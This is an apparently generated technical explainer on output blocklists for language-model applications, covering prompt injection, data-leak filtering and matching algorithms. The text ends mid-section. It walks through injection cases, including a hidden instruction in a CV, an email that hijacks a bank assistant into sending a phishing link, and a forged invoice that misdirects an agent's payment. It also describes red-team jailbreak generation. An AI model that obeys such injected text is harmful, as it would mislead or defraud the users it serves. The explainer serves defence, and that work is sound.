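# Output blocklists for language models: lists of past malicious responses and known personal data, and what they miss under prompt injection

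## What an output blocklist is and what it is asked to catch

An output blocklist is a stored set of texts, patterns or fingerprints that an application compares with each response from a language model before passing it on. If the response matches an entry, the application blocks it, redacts the matching part or holds the whole response for a person to review. Some entries are responses that a model gave during successful attacks, real or simulated. Others are data that must not leak, such as customers' account numbers, passport numbers and passwords.

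The main threat behind such lists is prompt injection, a term coined in 2022 for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A blocklist is largely an attempt to stop these attacks from exposing sensitive information. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, published the third version of its list for language-model applications in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time running, even though few incidents are on record. Disclosure of sensitive information came second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

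### The path of a request

When a customer types a question into a bank's support assistant, the application fetches material that might help answer it, such as help pages, recent transactions or an email the customer forwarded. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An input filter checks the question and, in a careful design, the fetched material too. The application then combines all of this with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and passes it to the model as one long text. An output filter checks the model's response before the customer sees it.

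A blocklist runs at that last check. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a three-layer chatbot design whose final layer also runs there, after the model has finished and before the response is delivered. That layer combines yes-or-no rules about the response with a test of how closely the response resembles the system prompt, so a blocklist is only part of it.

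The model's output often goes to recipients other than the customer. Many applications now run the model as an agent, so its output can be a command to a tool, such as one to send an email or query a database. Delivering that output means running the command. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, advises developers to run output from every channel through the same filter, including the messages that agents send each other. A blocklist that checks only the chat window will miss an account number that the agent writes into an email.

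Most chat applications show the response word by word as the model produces it, which they can't do if a filter has to check the complete answer first. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, describes a compromise. The application shows the text while the check runs and removes it if the filter finds a match, though the user may have read it by then.

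### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose a recipe assistant has instructions to discuss only cooking, and a user tells it to drop that restriction and write a poem about trains. The injection succeeds if the assistant writes the poem.

In an indirect injection, the injected text arrives inside a page, a file or a tool result, and its writer may never touch the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve them for interview. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that indirect injections often harm the application's user.

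A language model can follow text in a CV as if it were an order from its operator, and SQL injection, an older fault, helps to explain why. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and any command syntax in the input runs as part of the command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which set the command's structure before adding the input, so that the database can only read the input as data. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell the command from the data. Natural language has no grammar of that kind, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. The model uses the same operation to turn the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV into vectors in the same space, then predicts the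 next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything before it.

Developers can label the parts of the input, for example by wrapping the CV in tags or adding a warning that everything between the tags is only material to read. This is useful practice, but it creates no hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). The labels are more text in the same stream, and the model has to weigh them correctly every time.

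*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same space without some enforced separation between them. The theorem still allows for very low failure rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio between these rates means little. But 3.77% is about one attempt in 27, and an attacker can send 27 emails for almost nothing.

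### What a successful attack leaves in the response

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to invade privacy, get forbidden output, make the system work against its purpose, or make it unusable. A blocklist can match only the text of the response, so it is more useful here to sort attacks by what ends up in that text. Apart from attacks that only make the system unusable, there are three possible results.

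**Disclosure of protected data.** The response contains something the recipient has no right to, such as a password from the system prompt or another customer's account number. Much of this data is personally identifiable information (PII), which identifies a person alone or in combination with other data. A blocklist can in principle recognise a disclosure if the data is on the list and appears in a form that the comparison can match. Data that identifies a person only in combination is harder to list. A birth date, a postcode and an employer may together single out one person, but nobody would put any of the three on a list by itself.

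**Text that breaks policy** includes abuse, dangerous instructions, fraud scripts and links to fake login pages. A blocklist can recognise such text only if the text resembles a recorded bad response or contains an address already known to be malicious, so the list misses the first response of a new kind.

A hijacked answer or action may contain neither a known malicious response nor known personal data. For example, if a hidden line in a CV works, the model recommends an interview, and it may use exactly the words it would use for a good candidate. A blocklist checks only the response, so when the wording is identical, it must block both the honest recommendation and the hijacked one or pass both. Better matching does not help.

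NIST lists demonstrated attacks of this sort that made a system summarise its sources wrongly or hide some of them from the user. With agents, the attacker may not need to inject an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does through the arguments of its tool calls. For example, an agent that pays invoices might copy an account number from a forged invoice and send the right sum to the wrong person, using a payment order that contains nothing secret or offensive.

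*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* argues for an output layer because an attacker cannot succeed unless the malicious content appears in the model's output. This is sound for leaks and forbidden text, provided every output is checked. It is only weakly true for a hijack, where the output does appear but looks like ordinary work. There is also little research on the actions agents take. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on agent security and found that 66% dealt with hostile input, such as injections and jailbreaks, while 4.7% dealt with weaknesses in the agent's actions, such as tool misuse.

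### Two kinds of entry

Recorded bad responses and protected data sit on the same list, but they behave quite differently.

The practice of listing protected data comes from data-loss prevention, software that companies have long used to scan outgoing email and file transfers for confidential material. Unit 42, the research unit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same technique as a standard guardrail for language models. In its description, the filter blocks or redacts a response that contains a phone number or internal code the model has picked up. Entries can cover many kinds of data. Yekrangi, Chatbri and colleagues, in *A Guardrail Framework for Sensitive Financial Information Protection*, count PII, financial records, health data and proprietary business information as sensitive because unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction could harm someone. The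 list can also be very short. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a filter that held only the application's own system prompt.

Entries that record bad responses are closer to the signatures in antivirus software, which compares files with fingerprints of known malicious programs. Signature matching takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it misses new programs because they have no signature yet. David C warns developers against the equivalent for inputs, a list of known attack phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. The warning also applies to recorded responses, since a model can word the same harmful answer in as many ways. It applies less to protected data such as account numbers, which have no synonyms. A leaked number is useful to the attacker only if the digits can be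 recovered, though the attacker may get the model to disguise them.

The two kinds of match also tend to have different causes. A response that repeats one from an earlier attack probably comes from a new attack, while one that contains an account number most likely comes from a customer asking about their own account. This is one reason to handle matches differently. AWS recommends masking most kinds of sensitive data, which leaves the rest of the answer usable, and blocking the whole response when it contains credentials such as private keys.

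### Other filters in the same position

A blocklist shares its place on the request path with other checks, and products often bundle them together.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so unlike a list of past responses, it can score text it has not seen before. Yekrangi and colleagues at the Bank of New York built one for financial data. They turned each of 17,495 texts, most of them synthetic, into a vector of 1,536 numbers and trained two neural networks against each other. One network produced vectors like those of sensitive text, and the other learned to tell risky vectors from harmless ones. With a classifier, however, nobody can trace a block to a specific entry. Using a second language model to judge the response has similar merits, but it requires running another model on each request.

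A format rule describes what a response must look like. FINOS suggests checking whether an answer is too long, is in an unexpected language, or isn't valid JSON (a common data format) when the application expects JSON. Writing such a rule requires no knowledge of any secret or attack. A pattern entry on a blocklist, such as one for sixteen digits in groups of four, looks similar but describes something that must not appear. It will flag card numbers that are in nobody's records, including invented ones. Patterns work well for email addresses and web domains, but poorly for people's names, which have no fixed format and may be public or private depending on the case.

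An allow-list blocks everything except what is on it. The most relevant kind is the destination allow-list, which lets data go only to named recipients or hosts, whatever the data contains. It would stop the forged invoice above if the thief's account was not among the approved payees. A blocklist would stop it only if somebody had already recorded that account as fraudulent.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

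Suppose that an application produces 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and that its filter gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless responses | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. So more than half of the flags are mistakes, even though the filter flags only 1% of harmless responses.

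Precision depends on how common harm is. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of harmful responses in the traffic,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If one response in a thousand is harmful and the filter stays the same, precision drops to about 7%. Published figures are therefore hard to apply to live use. Yekrangi and colleagues report that their classifier reached a recall of 0.98, while two commercial services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, had high precision but much lower recall. Both services are general content-safety tools, not blocklists, and have no special focus on financial data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a list of account numbers would perform. Their precision figures also depend on the mix of texts in the dataset, about 58% of which are risky. On traffic with that mix, the filter in the table would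 have a precision of 99%.

A filter that scores similarity also needs a threshold, and lowering it means fewer missed detections but more false alarms. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* sets its threshold to miss as few system prompt leaks as possible, even though this causes more false alarms.

Recall can also mislead, because the tester decides what counts as harmful. If a test counts only leaked secrets, a filter can score 100% recall and still let through every hijacked CV recommendation.

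## How the list is built from past outputs, simulated attacks and personal records

A bank that wants to block its customers' account numbers already has them in a database and only has to export them in a suitable form. Past malicious responses are harder to collect because they are scattered through the logs among millions of ordinary answers. Somebody has to find them, decide what was wrong with each one and choose which words to store. Most published work on this task covers similar filters, such as lists of forbidden social-media posts or of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules.

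### From a logged response to an entry

Collecting past malicious responses depends on logs that record the question, the retrieved material, the response and any tool calls, so that an attack can be reconstructed. OWASP's *Input threats* lists later investigation as one purpose of such monitoring, because some attacks only show up as a series of events. Users' complaints are a second source, and FINOS recommends giving users an easy way to send them. Both sources are biased towards attacks that somebody noticed, so a hijacked answer that reads like ordinary work will rarely reach an analyst.

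The analyst then labels each response, because the model may have refused a logged attack. To get a set of confirmed jailbreaks for *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic grader that gives each response a refusal score and a jailbreak score from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the refusal score was below 0.6 and the jailbreak score was at least 0.6.

Suspicious wording is also weak evidence of an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of web data for phrases typical of injections. The researchers confirmed only 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections. The same phrases can occur in tutorials, documentation and news stories about prompt injection, so the reviewers looked at a 1,000-character window around each match. A bank assistant that teaches customers about phishing will likewise produce harmless responses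 that contain suspicious phrases.

Mistakes in building the list cause false alarms later. Chang and colleagues filled their lists automatically from public datasets, which they ranked by likes and downloads. Their system flagged a harmless request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it matched a stored "jailbreak" that also asked for a travel itinerary. They attribute such errors to cautious matching, but the parts of the stored prompt that they print contain nothing harmful, so mislabeling seems the better explanation.

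Next, the analyst cuts the response down to the part that marks the attack. Take an invented incident at the bank. A customer forwards an email to the support assistant and asks what it is about. A hidden line in the email hijacks the model, which replies:

> Thanks for checking with us, Priya. We have paused your card as a precaution. To restore it, please confirm your details at harbourbank-restore.example by 6 pm today. Is there anything else I can help you with?

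If the analyst stores the whole reply for exact matching, the entry will match only the same reply to another customer called Priya with the same deadline. If the filter uses embedding similarity, which compares meaning, the entry will match too much, because the assistant writes three of the four sentences every day to customers whose cards the bank really has paused. An entry for the phrase "please confirm your details at" would also match honest replies.

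The web address makes a good blocklist entry because ordinary replies don't contain it and this scam can't work without it, however the model words the rest. But the attacker can register a new address, and the entry will also block a reply that warns customers about the old one.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice when they built a library of past moderation cases from posts on the social platform Xiaohongshu. They argue that a whole post adds noise, while a summary can lose the words that make the post harmful. For each case they keep suspicious passages word for word, typically six to eight, along with a summary of 150 to 200 words.

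Removing duplicates is easy for short fragments. If a thousand replies from one campaign contain the same address, the list needs only one entry for it. Removing duplicates takes more care when the list works by similarity. Lu and colleagues' system labels a new post by a vote among the closest stored cases, so ten copies of one case would count as ten votes. Duplicates can also spoil a test if one copy goes on the list and another into the test set.

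Before deploying an entry, the developer tests it on harmless traffic. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) automated this test in *Rapid Response* for patterns that match attack prompts. A language model wrote a pattern from one attack, and a program checked that the pattern matched the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts. If the pattern failed, the program sent the reason back to the model, which wrote another, up to five attempts in all. Lu and colleagues instead tune a separate similarity threshold for each entry, using safe and forbidden posts. An entry with only subtle signs of harm requires a closer match.

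Testing entries one at a time can hide a problem, because their errors add up. If entry *i* flags a share *f*ᵢ of harmless responses, a list of *m* entries flags at most

*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ

of them, and it comes close to that if the entries rarely misfire on the same response. A thousand entries that each flag one harmless response in 10,000 could therefore flag nearly 10% of harmless traffic. The whole list needs a test too.

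The result also depends on which harmless text the tester picks. Arize's *Guardrails*, a vendor's documentation, describes a filter that compares messages with a small set of bad examples (Arize recommends ten). In a test on prompts, it caught 86.43% of 656 jailbreaks and flagged 13.95% of 2,000 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were role-play requests that resemble jailbreaks. Few bank customers write those, so a bank, which could not tolerate a false positive rate that high, would probably see a lower one.

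Deploying a list is the easy part, and speed is probably the best argument for using one. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system at Meta that developers can correct at once, without retraining, by changing its stored examples. On Microsoft's Azure, a custom trained filter needs at least 50 examples and can take several hours to train, while a blocklist needs no training but matches only exact text. Microsoft's *Custom categories (rapid)* describes an option between the two, in which the developer opens an incident, adds sample texts and gets matching by meaning without training.

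### Simulated attacks

A new application has no past malicious responses to put on the list, so its developer has to generate some through simulated attacks. A red team (testers who play the attacker) attacks the application and saves the response each time an attack succeeds. The team should test the developer's own system, because the wording of a malicious response depends on the model, the system prompt and the tools. Responses from someone else's chatbot will contain the wrong phrases and product names.

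The team also has to repeat each attack, since a model often answers the same prompt differently each time. Sidik and Rokach (2026) saw this in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* when they tested a filter for response text, an optional part of AgentWarden, their system for limiting which tools an AI agent can use. In one live trial, the small model Qwen2.5 7B produced dangerous text on the second of three attempts. If the model refuses during a test, the filter has no dangerous text to catch, so the team can't tell from that test how well the filter works.

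Sidik and Rokach saved four dangerous responses containing instructions for taking remote control of a computer or stealing passwords and cloud credentials. They replayed these fixed texts to the filter together with three harmless ones. The filter caught all four dangerous responses and flagged none of the harmless ones.

Seven cases are weak evidence. A filter with 50% recall would catch four out of four one time in 16, and a filter that flagged half of all harmless responses would pass three out of three one time in eight. All four dangerous texts came from one model. In a separate trial, the same filter raised a false alarm when it classed the tags around a tool call as violent crime. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, so its score doesn't measure how well a blocklist would work, and a blocklist made from those four texts would catch them by definition.

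The method is still useful for blocklists. A developer can save a set of bad responses and check after every change that the list still catches the ones it used to, as long as nobody wrote the entries from those responses.

A red team can also stretch one attack into many. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that edits a newly found jailbreak into several variations and hands each to a different tester, to see how well its patches hold. Peng and colleagues automated the production of variants and measured how far a few examples go. They worked on the input side, with filters that read the prompt before the model does. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they gave the defence as little as one successful example. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at a range of harmful requests. They compared five ways of using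 this material:

- search patterns that a model writes from each attack
- further training, or fine-tuning, of a language model that classifies prompts
- a simple statistical classifier that works on the prompts' embeddings
- showing the classifying model the five most similar stored attacks as examples
- adding a protective reminder to the end of the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning did best. After one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%, averaged over three target models. A variant might disguise the request with a different code. The search patterns also did well on familiar attacks, cutting their success more than 15-fold after one example. But the patterns and the embedding classifier, the two methods closest to a blocklist, lost much more of their effect on the variants than fine-tuning did.

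The imitations also helped fine-tuning most. The full set cut the share of attacks that got through the fine-tuned filter from about 12% to about 1.3%, counting familiar and unfamiliar attacks together. It only roughly halved the attackers' success against the patterns and the embedding classifier.

Peng and colleagues generated prompts, but an output blocklist is built from responses, so a developer using their method would have to run every imitation through the application and label the responses. Some of that work would be wasted, because many of the imitations did not faithfully reproduce the original attack.

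Later systems have mostly used fine-tuning. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains a small classifier that checks both prompts and responses. The new version goes live if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reaches 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

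A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models that generate its training data handle poorly. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continuously on attacks from an automated attacker that also keeps evolving. It reached an average recall of 95.0% on nine benchmarks.

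### The closest thing to a direct test

Nobody seems to have published a test of a plain list of past malicious responses against prompt injection. The closest work is by Chang and colleagues, whose system stores about 900 responses from successful jailbreaks in JailbreakBench, a public collection. A language-model agent obtains a score for how similar each new response is to the stored ones, and uses it to decide whether to block the response.

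The response check was tested on jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with fairly weak safety training. The system's input filter missed 13.7% of them. The response check caught 15.9% of those misses, raising the share of jailbreaks stopped from 86.3% to 88.5%. The full system flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

This is a small gain for 900 stored responses, though the input filter had already removed the easier cases. The output check of Llama Guard 4, a trained classifier, caught 13.7% of the jailbreaks its input check had missed. The store therefore did about as well as the classifier, although each was tested on a different set of missed jailbreaks. AutoDefense, a group of language-model agents that reads only responses, caught 47.3%, but it was tested on all the jailbreaks, including the easy ones.

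It's unclear whether the figure would be higher or lower for prompt injection. Jailbreaks produce forbidden text, which is more likely to resemble earlier cases than a leaked record or the output of a hijacked task is. But past responses from the deployer's own model might match better than a public collection does. An exact-match filter would presumably catch fewer reworded answers than this agent did.

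### Personal records and planted values

For protected data, data-loss-prevention products already have a technique called exact data matching. Unlike a pattern entry, it flags only numbers that belong to a customer. The company exports the relevant columns from its database, computes a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of each value and uploads the hashes. Equal values always give equal hashes, so the filter hashes every string of the right shape in a response and looks for the result among the uploaded hashes. A hash doesn't display the original value, but an attacker can recover short numbers by trying them all.

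A real customer's account number can still appear in an output by chance. British account numbers have eight digits, so there are 100 million possible numbers. If a bank has a million accounts, about 1% of random eight-digit numbers, such as order references, will match one.

Requiring a second field removes most of these accidental matches. In Microsoft's version, a rule has a primary element, such as a social security number, and supporting elements, such as a last name within a set number of characters. More supporting evidence gives a match higher confidence. If the right surname appears near the order reference by chance one time in a thousand, the rate of accidental matches falls from one in 100 to one in 100,000. But the rule misses a leak when the model gives the number alone. A bank could block responses that contain both fields and send those with only the number for review.

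A canary value is a fake record that the company plants among the real ones, such as a nonexistent customer with an account number the bank has never issued. No legitimate request should return it, so a match strongly suggests an attack or a fault, and the blocklist entry exposes nobody's data. Canaries are better at catching bulk leaks than single ones. With one fake per 1,000 records, a response that lists 100 random customers will include a fake about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a response that reveals one customer.

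Developers can also plant a random string in the system prompt. The filter catches the string if the model repeats the whole prompt, but the string may not appear in a paraphrase.

### Refusals as a warning sign

Some entries describe the stock answers that a model gives when it resists abuse. FINOS suggests looking for these because repeated refusals can be a sign that somebody is probing for weaknesses. A refusal is harmless, so the application should deliver it but count it, and send an alert when the count for one user or one document gets too high.

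Phrases used to detect refusals need as much care as any other entry. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) lists 42 strings that its experiments used for this purpose, including "I'm sorry" and "I can't assist", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A bank using this list would count "Your card is not blocked" as a refusal because it contains "is not". Some entries are also redundant, since any response that contains "I cannot create" already contains "cannot".

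Counting refusals by user makes sense for direct attacks. In an indirect injection, the user who triggers the refusals may be the victim, perhaps someone whose inbox holds a dozen copies of the same hostile email, so the investigator should start with the document that carried the injection. Counting refusals also misses any attack that succeeds on the first attempt.

### Updating and expiry

Attackers change their methods, so a list of past attacks loses coverage if nobody adds to it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a classifier of jailbreak prompts becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. When they trained the classifier only on the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own verdicts, with no new human labels,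 cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

A blocklist would probably go out of date faster than a classifier, because a classifier can recognise some attacks that it hasn't seen. A blocklist's own matches mostly repeat what is already on the list, so new entries have to come from a person or another detector. In Chang and colleagues' system, when the response check catches a jailbreak that the input filter missed, the system adds the prompt to the input filter's list. The list started empty, and the input filter's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. It rose fastest for jailbreaks that reuse a template.

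How often to update the list depends on how much harm one failure can do. The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* patches every 24 hours, reasoning that an attacker who finds a jailbreak may only benefit from a few queries before the next patch. That may be acceptable if the attacker needs many answers over a long project, but it does little for a customer whose account details leak in one response.

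There is less evidence on when to delete an entry. Age alone is a weak reason, because an attacker can reuse an old method with no extra work. Ming and colleagues keep every past threat in their training data, and after six rounds their classifier still detected the early ones well. Entries that keep misfiring or no longer fit the deployer's policy are better candidates for removal. In Lu and colleagues' dataset of 50,000 posts, one policy change gave 10,000 posts a different label. Lu and colleagues store the reason for each decision with the case, so a later reviewer can see why the case is there.

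Protected records are uploaded from the customer database, so a new account has no protection until the next upload, and a closed one stays on the list until somebody removes it. Microsoft's *Refresh your exact data match sensitive information source table file* allows up to five refreshes in 24 hours. Even if a company spaces them evenly, a new record can go unprotected for almost five hours. Each refresh overwrites the whole table, so if an export leaves out half the customers, those customers lose their protection until a later refresh restores them.

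## How a response is compared with the list

An up-to-date list helps only if the filter recognises an entry when it appears in a response. The strictest test is an exact match, which a single extra space can defeat. Looser tests catch more variants of an entry but also match more harmless text.

Suppose a developer at the bank tries out the support assistant on a dummy customer, and it replies:

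> The card number on file is 4111 1111 1111 1111.

A reply might contain a public test number that programmers use to try out payment pages. The number belongs to nobody, so the filter should release the reply, but several of the methods below would block it.

### Normalisation

The filter first converts a copy of the response to a standard form. It typically puts everything in lower case, removes spaces and hyphens inside numbers, and replaces unusual versions of a character (such as the wide digits in some East Asian text) with the ordinary one. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* also decodes URL encoding and Base64 (a way of writing any data in 64 common characters) in prompts, and the same steps work on responses. The developer must convert the list entries in the same way, or they will not match the response.

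In the example, removing the spaces gives 4111111111111111.

Normalisation can also create false matches. If a reply lists the years 2019 2020 2021 2022, removing the spaces produces a sixteen-digit number. Decoding has a similar problem, because many ordinary words, including "card", are valid Base64 and decode to gibberish. The filter should therefore search both the original text and the decoded copy. It should also record where each character came from, so that it can redact the right part of the original.

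Names change form in some languages, so a filter that looks for them has to reduce words to their basic form or store every form. In Polish, for example, "Anna Kowalska" becomes "Anny Kowalskiej" in the genitive.

### Exact search for many entries

The Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975, finds every list entry that appears in a response in a single pass over the text. Searching for each entry separately would take about two billion comparisons for a list of a million entries and a 2,000-character response.

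The algorithm first merges the entries into a tree of characters, where entries that begin with the same characters share a branch. It then adds links that show where to continue when a partial match fails. Suppose the list holds the account numbers 41117302 and 11173085, and a response contains 411173085. The search follows the first entry for seven digits, up to 4111730, but the next digit is 8 and the entry has a 2. The last six digits it has read, 111730, are also the first six digits of the second entry. A link leads to that point in the tree, so the search reads 8 and 5 and finds the second entry without rereading any digits.

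The search time depends on the length of the response and the number of matches. The number of entries hardly affects it, though a longer list needs more memory.

The match in this example is a mistake because the response contains a nine-digit number, not an account number. The developer can prevent this by requiring that the characters on either side of a match are not digits.

### Patterns with a checksum

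A pattern entry for card numbers matches any sixteen digits, including order references and the list of years above. Many of these false matches fail the Luhn check, which most card numbers pass. The check doubles every second digit, starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

In the test number, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 7 × 2 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. The list of years adds up to 42 and fails.

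One random number in ten passes the check-digit test, so the test removes about 90% of accidental matches. It can't be used on identifiers without a check digit, such as US social security numbers.

Hans Peter Luhn designed the check to catch typing errors, so any single wrong digit makes a number fail. This is a weakness in a leak filter, because if the model gets one digit of a customer's card number wrong, the filter releases the number. But for each of the sixteen positions, only one replacement digit would make the number pass again. An attacker who suspects one wrong digit therefore has only sixteen candidates to try.

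### Looking the number up

The Luhn check shows that a number could be a card number, but not that it belongs to a customer. To check that, the filter has to look the number up in the bank's records. The test number is not in those records, so the filter releases the reply.

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes a filter of this kind for a simulated company assistant whose secrets are nine-digit project codes. The filter checks each nine-digit number in a response against a database of known codes, and replaces the number or triggers a review if it matches. If 1,000 of the billion possible numbers were codes, a random nine-digit number would match one time in a million, compared with one in 100 in the earlier example of a bank's account numbers.

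If the full table is too large to keep in fast memory, a Bloom filter can rule out most unlisted numbers without a search of the table. The filter is a row of *m* bits, all 0 at first. To add an entry, the program uses *k* different hash functions to turn it into *k* positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a number from a response, the program computes its positions with the same functions. If any of those bits is 0, the number is not on the list. If they are all 1, it probably is, but other entries may have set those bits by chance.

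With *n* entries, the probability that a number not on the list matches by chance is

*p* ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*,

and the best number of hash functions is

*k* = (*m*/*n*) ln 2.

Substituting the second formula into the first gives the number of bits needed per entry for a chosen error rate *p*, *m*/*n* = −ln *p* / (ln 2)². With *p* = 0.001, a million entries need about 14.4 bits each, or 1.8 MB in all, and 10 hash functions.

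The test number therefore has a 99.9% chance of being cleared immediately. If it is not, the program looks it up in the full table, does not find it and releases it. A chance match delays the reply slightly but does not block it.

The developer has to choose the filter's size in advance. If the list grows to two million entries and the row stays the same length, the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 5.7%. A basic Bloom filter also can't delete an entry, because setting its bits back to 0 might erase others. A bank that rebuilds the filter at every refresh avoids both problems.

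A Bloom filter saves little memory for a million card numbers, since the full list takes only 8 MB at 8 bytes per number. It saves much more when a list has billions of entries.

### Shared runs of words

Recorded bad responses and confidential documents are longer than card numbers, and a model may repeat only part of such a response or document. An n-gram filter therefore looks for any run of *n* words or tokens that the response shares with an entry. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines such a filter for cleaning training data, and the definition also works for responses. If *F* is the set of all n-grams in the entries, a text matches when at least one of its n-grams is in *F*. The program stores *F* in a hash table and looks up each n-gram in the text.

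Suppose the blocklist contains a past leak, "The card number on file is", followed by a real customer's number. The developer's test reply shares its first six words with this entry. The filter blocks the reply if *n* = 6 and releases it if *n* = 7. Because the filter compares only wording, the result would be the same if the test reply contained another customer's real number.

A smaller *n* catches copies that have been edited more heavily, but it also matches more common phrases. Some filters count characters instead. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an optional filter that hid suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces. Balashov and colleagues' system scans responses for long stretches of internal documents and for strings that decode to text from those documents. When an attacker got the model to output a confidential file in Base64,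 the decoding check flagged it, and the system cut the response short and added a warning.

### Checking each token during generation

A filter can also run inside the model's own generation loop. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built such a filter, called MemFree, to stop models from reciting their training text. It repeats these steps for every token:

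1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token.
2. The program adds the proposed token to the nine before it and looks up this 10-gram in a Bloom filter of 10-grams from the training text.
3. If the 10-gram is there, the program rules out the token and tries another.
4. The first token that passes becomes part of the response.

Each proposed token needs only one lookup, because all earlier 10-grams have already passed the check. One processor core did 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds, so speed is not a problem.

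The training text took up about 800 GB. A Bloom filter of all its 10-grams would have needed 40.5 GB, so Ippolito and colleagues stored only repeated ones, which models are more likely to memorise. That reduced the filter to 1.6 GB. Its error rate of about 1% requires 9.6 bits per entry, so by the formula above it held roughly 1.3 billion 10-grams.

A model with 6 billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000 passages from its training text word for word without MemFree, and only four with it. The filter did not include those four because each occurred fewer than ten times in the training text. Close copies still got through because the model could change a word or a space and continue.

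Replacing a token suits prose better than data. If a bank used this method on account numbers, the model would replace the forbidden digits with others, and a customer could end up with a wrong number that looks right. The method can also act too late. If the program blocks only the last digit of a 16-digit card number, the user already has the first fifteen and can calculate the last with the Luhn check. The developer also needs control over the model's token probabilities, which many hosted models do not offer.

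*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) uses patterns instead of stored text. In one experiment, models summarised records from a human-resources dataset, and the system learned filters that stop a summary as soon as it starts to leak protected information. Most leaks were names, so the filters look at the words before the name. One filter matches any of four common lead-ins, such as "called", followed by a capitalised word. The filters raised the share of safe summaries for most models without significantly reducing the amount of permitted information. Gemma3-12B gained little because 98.2% of its summaries were already safe. These filters can catch names that aren't on any list, but they would also stop some harmless text, such as a sentence about a dog called Max.

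### Near-duplicates

An n-gram filter gives the same result for one shared phrase as for a complete copy. To measure how much two texts have in common, a program can cut each one into overlapping runs of words, often called shingles, and compare the two sets. The Jaccard similarity of sets *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

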